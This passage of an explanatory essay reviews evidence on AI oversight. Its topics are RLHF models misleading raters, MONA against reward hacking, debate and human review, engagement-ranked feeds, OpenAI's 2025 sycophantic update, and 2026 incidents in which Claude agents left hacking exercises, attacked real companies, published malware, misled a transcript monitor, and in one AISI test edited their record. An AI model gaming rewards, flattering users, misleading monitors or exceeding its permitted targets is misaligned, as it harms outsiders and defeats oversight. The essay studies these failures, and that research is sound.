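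Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. This seems right for agents with access to real systems, because an agent that too readily decides its surroundings are fake can do real harm, whether it is playing a role or pursuing a goal. Such behaviour is less clear evidence about a model's lasting goals, because the same model might act differently if it had conclusive evidence that the people involved were real.

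Researchers often try to settle such questions by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but this may become less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. An experiment that varies the evidence that the situation is simulated, while keeping the task and its incentives the same, would depend less on the model's own account. Role-play becomes the more likely explanation if the agent stops attacking only when it has strong evidence that the people are real, whereas instrumental reasoning becomes more likely if it stops only when the attack no longer helps with the task.

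## Experiments on human approval and correction

People can reduce the harm from an agent's reckless plans by reviewing and rejecting them before the agent acts. As in the off-switch game, the protection depends on how often people judge correctly. Researchers have measured how often people misjudge the work of AI systems, and what happens when developers train a system to win people's approval.

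### Training on approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score well on a reward model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes errors harder to spot. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the stories, they used one reward model learned from judgements of similar answers and another learned from the general preferences of chatbot users. They rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because their raters usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

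Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests. Correct judgements earned them more money.

| Task | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, specialised reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
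| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more outputs after training, although the models had hardly become more accurate. In the first row, the raters' judgments ended up less accurate than a coin toss. The trained models invented statistics, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that still passed the raters' tests. The raters spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training, so laziness doesn't explain their errors. As with Armstrong's siren worlds, the selection favored outputs that passed inspection, whether or not they were correct.

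Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the original study's training. The code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward models did not receive the stories. Under these conditions, a model can learn to sound right but not to be right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

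They then reran the training with the general reward model and the full stories, using a newer language model that reasoned before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The 2024 study's first author told them that the reward model's limited access to the story was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues respond that those judges had other aids. They did not repeat the human study. The code had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions for the programming model, which they did not retrain.

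The 2024 figures are therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. They better fit the narrower case of a system that learns from a judge who cannot check the facts. The human raters were nearly in that position, because although they had the whole story, they had three minutes for 5,000 tokens that take perhaps a quarter of an hour to read. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on users' ratings. The best-known example is the sycophantic ChatGPT update of 2025.

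### Approval in place of outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use approval to prevent a different problem. Some tricks take several steps, and an early action that looks harmless sets up a reward later. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn the whole trick even if no person would recognise it. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" and comes from Google DeepMind, changes what the agent gets credit for:

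1. The agent takes one action.
2. An overseer estimates how useful that action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what happens next.
3. Training credits the action with this approval and any immediate reward, but with nothing that comes later.

The agent can still learn long plans, but training encourages only those whose steps the overseer already considers worthwhile.

In one test, an agent on a small grid is meant to push a single box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, so it can earn more by blocking the camera and delivering two boxes. If delivering one box takes 10 steps and blocking the camera to deliver two takes 25, the totals are 0.90 and 1.75. Ordinary training credits the blocking move with the reward from the extra box. Under MONA, the agent loses 0.01 for that move and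 gets no approval for it, so training does not encourage it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the project's published data, that agents blocked the camera to deliver a second box 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA, which produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time.

The other two experiments used a Gemini language model. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. The overseer checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. Ordinary training taught the model to write trivial tests. The resulting model earned a higher measured reward than the MONA model, but its programs did worse on hidden tests.

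In the other experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewrite. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model hinted at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality did not catch this. The model trained with MONA left nationality out and scored about as well as is possible without it.

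In these tests, agents trained with MONA missed out only on reward that the designers did not want them to earn. On other tasks, MONA could also keep agents from learning useful strategies. When the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in 2016, one of its moves looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved the move, so an agent trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using the method on current systems, because developers can still mostly detect and fix the ways those systems earn unintended reward.

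The approval also has to be a forecast of how an action will turn out, rather than the observed result. When Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the result as approval, the hints about nationality came back. Heath replaced the perfect approval in the grid game with a learned overseer. The best version prevented the trick, but the agent did what it was supposed to do only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it is weak evidence of how good a learned overseer could be.

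MONA does not prevent single-step tricks, so an agent still gains by making a bad step look good to its overseer. Language models or formulas supplied the approval in these tests. The tests show what the method does with a given judgement, but people would still have to make sound judgements.

### Help with judging

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person chooses between the answers. Researchers often compare this with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and is assigned the wrong one half the time.

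Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025) recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge claims about the disease. Carro, Mester and colleagues (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026) asked non-experts about little-known developments in science and technology, and arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) had people check facts in sentences written by Gemini, concentrating on 280 that an AI fact-checker was unsure about.

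| Study | Help | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Same | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Same | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Same | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Jain and colleagues | The AI's search results and quoted evidence | 69.3% | 73.3% |

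In the first two studies, debate improved on people's first guesses, but a single adviser did not. In Jain and colleagues' study, unaided raters could search the web, and showing raters two opposing AI arguments did not improve on that. Debate may therefore be a good substitute for research when people have no time to do it, but add little when they can do it.

People also remain far from reliable despite these gains. After a debate, Carro and colleagues' judges were still wrong 42% of the time. Judges who were at least 85% sure, about a quarter of the total, did better and were right three times in four. Discussing the question in groups after the debate did not improve accuracy, but combining judges' separate votes did.

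Some developers would replace human judges with AI models that are weaker than the system being judged. Two such models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered about 85% of Carro and colleagues' questions correctly without help, far more than people did with help. After the models read the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

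An AI critic can also help during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic arguing against each solution, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. This worked only with a length limit on the critiques, which was 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing long critiques, because the judge mistook length for quality. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

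This kind of help may also weaken as systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which debate succeeded most often, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system got stronger.

### When a person's decision is a real check

Reviewers need enough time to check the work they are given. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. By April 2026 it had roughly done so. The total number of changes had grown by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read.

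| Share of code changes | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Since the total tripled, these shares imply that about nine times as many changes went through without human review. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, and handled the extra load mostly by approving changes without comment. These reviewers may still have read the code, and the company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes than before. But He and colleagues point out that counting undone changes misses many defects. The company's chosen target was the number of completed changes, which did not show that each change was getting less review.

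A reviewer also needs information that does not come from the system's own case for its proposal. In Rahman and colleagues' study, when a mistaken adviser contradicted people who had been right, only 49.3% of them kept their answer. Jain and colleagues found a similar weakness when they varied what their fact-checker displayed. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict were right about 85% of the time on sentences it had judged correctly, but did significantly worse than unaided raters on those it had got wrong. When raters saw only the search results and quotations, they did better than unaided raters on the sentences it had judged correctly and no worse on the others. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

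The kind of help that works best for raters changes with experience. Once the raters in Jain and colleagues' study had more practice, seeing the evidence did not help them, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes mathematically when a person can rely on such checks. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these errors together let a false claim through at most 40% of the time, the claim would pass five checks in a row at most about 1% of the time. The 40% limit must hold whatever has happened earlier in the conversation. This is a demanding condition because the AI's answers can influence what the person asks next.

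Even a reviewer who spots a problem may approve a plan because there is no better one. Suppose a councillor thinks the traffic planner's ramp closure has a 70% chance of being worth +10 to the city and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Its expected value is +1, so approving it beats doing nothing. But if the bus lanes are ready and worth +4, the councillor should refuse the closure. The experiments on debate can't show how people behave when they lack an alternative, because participants always had another answer to choose and lost nothing by choosing it. At He and colleagues' company, a refused change did not count towards the target.

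People need the authority to refuse, and they need to see the doubtful cases. Jain and colleagues got their best results by accepting the AI's verdict when it was confident and asking people about the rest. Accuracy rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 91.3% when those people saw the evidence. But the AI made about 236 errors on the 1,918 sentences, and by these figures roughly 125 of them were in verdicts that no person saw. The same method would miss a planner's confident mistakes. People could at least estimate how many errors get through by checking a random sample of the confident verdicts.

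## Observations of AI systems in use

In a laboratory, researchers choose the proxy and measure something better alongside it. In a product, the proxy is usually whatever the company can measure, and people learn that it has gone wrong only if someone looks for the gap. In three well-documented cases, someone did:

| System | What it pursued | What people wanted | How the gap came to light | Who corrected it |
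| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twitter's feed, 2023 | Predicted engagement | Posts they say they value | Researchers asked users about each post | Users could opt out, and researchers tried other rankings |
| ChatGPT update, 2025 | Several rewards, including users' ratings | Honest, useful answers | Reactions after the release | OpenAI, within days |
| Claude agents, 2026 | Hidden data in a hacking exercise | A test that harmed nobody | Anthropic searched old transcripts | Anthropic, up to seven months later |

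### Feeds that rank by engagement

A social media feed is a very limited kind of planner. It predicts how a user will react to each post and shows the posts with the best predicted reactions. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of reaction, such as replying to a tweet or staying on it for at least two minutes. It scored reactions to individual tweets but did not score the effects of reading such tweets for a year.

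*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the choices of Twitter's ranking algorithm with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that the user followed. Each user read all of their tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one. The chronological tweets provide a baseline, since a feed might contain many angry tweets only because the user follows angry people.

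| Measure | Engagement ranking compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- |
| Anger in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the user's political opponents | +0.24 |
| User's feelings about those opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Wish to see more such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see more such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

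If the answers followed normal distributions, a political tweet from the engagement ranking would be angrier than a chronological one about 70% of the time, and users would prefer the chronological one about 55% of the time.

Twitter's internal tests found that the engagement ranking kept people on the site longer, so it raised the proxy. Users reported that it also served them slightly better than no ranking, except on politics. This effect is mild compared with that of the recommender in the earlier theorems, which eliminated everything that its score left out. But a measurement at one point in time may understate the effect because, as Milli and colleagues point out, the chronological feed also gets angrier if people learn to write the kind of tweets that the ranking favours.

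Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a similar result for X (formerly Twitter). Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the ranked feed than posts that matched them, apparently because people engage more with what they disagree with. The article adds that the feed drifts further from people's values as the algorithm gets better at reading their behaviour. That claim would support the argument's third premise, but testing it would require comparing weaker and stronger versions of the same ranking, and the researchers compared only one ranked feed with one unranked feed.

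Users' stated preferences are also only a proxy. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about 20 tweets for each user by how much the user said they wanted to see them. The resulting feed had less angry and partisan content, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the user's own side but about as much towards opponents. People who think citizens should hear from their opponents would call this another proxy failure. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced the hostility without showing users more of their own side. A platform could choose from far more than 20 tweets, so its results might differ.

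### Changing the ranking

Researchers have to change a ranking to find out how it affects people. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 election campaign, without X's help. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, which made up about a tenth of what participants saw. For a week, one group saw 91% fewer of these posts than its control group, and another saw 23% more.

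The group that saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than its control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. The group that saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than its own control group. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with at least three years of the recent trend in American attitudes. The confidence intervals are 0.2 to 4.1 and 0.2 to 4.8, so either effect could be close to zero. Seeing fewer hostile posts also made participants about 5 points out of 100 less angry while they read, but the survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions.

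Engagement didn't change significantly in either group, which suggests that a platform could use a better score without losing much engagement. The experiment was too small to confirm this. People who saw more hostile posts shared 1.07% of what they read, compared with 0.52% in their control group. That difference could be due to chance, but it would matter to a platform if it were real.

A larger experiment tested several new rankings over six months. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that they raised people's regard for their political opponents and slightly increased social trust, but did not significantly change well-being, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news. They also seem to have made the platforms slightly less pleasant to use, perhaps because reading about one's opponents is depressing. Correcting one omission in a score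 can therefore make something else worse, though this doesn't always happen. Northwestern University (2026) reports that demoting toxic posts and very frequent posters reduced exposure to toxic content while people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

Other experiments have found no political effect. During the 2020 election, researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, and the users' attitudes did not measurably change. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suggest why. In 2023 they assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the ranked feed became more engaged and moved towards conservative positions on current issues, though not towards a different party. People who switched away from it did not move back. According to the University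 of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, after the algorithm was turned off, users kept following accounts they had started following while it was on.

Switching a ranking off is therefore a poor test of whether it ever had an effect, and only partly undoes the effect. Whether this shift was a loss depends on one's politics, so the shift is better evidence that a ranking can change people in ways they did not ask for than that the ranking made them worse off.

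### A chatbot update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that developers rate a model's answers with several reward signals at once, and that for this update they added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update as a whole weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

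OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement on its own. Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 in users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If users' ratings carry 15% or 30% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall. At 45%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 6.80 to 6.65. Three changes that each moved 15% of the total weight to users' ratings would therefore look harmless one at a time, but together they would favor flattery. OpenAI has not published the weights it used.

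OpenAI had checked the update before releasing it. The automated test results looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy, although the company's written rules for its models explicitly discourage it. Users in a small trial also liked the new model. Only some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each model, thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to trust the users' approval over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

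The trial was unlikely to catch the problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. The new reward had trained the model to improve on similar measures, so a flattering model would do well on both the reward and the trial.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. The correction was quick but came after the release. OpenAI gives no figure for how much more sycophantic the model had become or how many people acted on its advice. It has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to hold back a model if experts have doubts about it, even when its test results are good.

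This episode is good evidence for the second and fifth premises, that the score will be a proxy and that people may not notice a failure in time. It provides almost no evidence about planning, because training made agreeable answers more likely without the model needing to predict the effects of flattery. The cause is also uncertain. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report testing the same update without the thumbs signal. We also can't tell from this case how often training on users' ratings goes wrong, because companies seldom publish investigations of updates that went well.

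### Agents that left their exercise

Anthropic's agents came much closer to being planners. Developers test how well a model can hack by having it break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of data. Claude models worked on such exercises for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a time and chose their own methods. They were told that they had no internet access, but not which systems they were allowed to attack. Because of a configuration error, they did have internet access.

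In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its old test runs and reported three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A further assessment in September added a fourth.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
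| --- | --- | --- |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, and took data | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed | Repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation |
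| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system when it couldn't reach its target | Eventually accepted that the company was real, and stopped |

Nobody at Anthropic or its testing partner intervened while this was happening. The fourth incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. The quickest correction came from the public software repository, whose security system removed Mythos 5's package in less than an hour, after other systems had already installed it.

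The first three incidents involved 6 of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched, or about 1 in 23,500. Most of those runs probably gave the model no opportunity to attack a stranger, so the rate among runs that did is likely higher. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious. Few companies publish the totals needed to estimate how common such failures are.

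In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had been told that nothing was real. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed. It now attributes the incidents both to the configuration error and to the models, which interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and pursued the task recklessly, even when that could do harm.

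The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic restarted the model at various points in its transcript and edited what it could see. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, which saw the same evidence without the preceding work, were much more likely to conclude that the internet was real. The research model's decision to stop also seems to have been partly luck. When Anthropic reran it from that moment, it stopped only about 5% of the time.

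Mythos 5's written reasoning also misled an AI monitor that Anthropic uses to review transcripts. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions in the incident, but about 50% after Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results. Human fact-checkers made a similar mistake when they saw an AI's reasoning alongside a wrong verdict.

In these four cases, pursuing goals that ended with the exercise was enough to harm outsiders. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. Mythos 5 did look for money, an instrumental goal in the sense of the fourth premise, but only to pay for something it needed for the exercise. Nothing suggests that it sought lasting influence or tried to avoid being switched off.

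The finding about concealment does not extend to the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) separate July 2026 test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a Mythos 5 agent invented several people to press a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Agents went beyond the test in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to think it could not succeed within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

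Flawed training tasks probably contributed to the incidents too, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Models could pass these tasks only, or most easily, by cheating. In spring 2026, the company found various problems in more than 10% of its training environments. Its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about these problems as false alarms.

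Anthropic had also trained a version of Mythos 5 on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. Employees found the version without these tasks much more usable, and it did only slightly worse on alignment tests, so Anthropic released that one. The company now thinks removing the tasks was a mistake that probably made the model more misaligned. As with the ChatGPT update, the people choosing between versions gave more weight to how much users would like the model than to weak evidence that it behaved worse.

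After the incidents, Anthropic paused its outside hacking tests and added monitors that stop a run when a model probes the limits of its environment. It also agreed to an independent investigation by METR. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because an AI auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour. The newer models also did harm only when they had correctly said that their surroundings were simulated.
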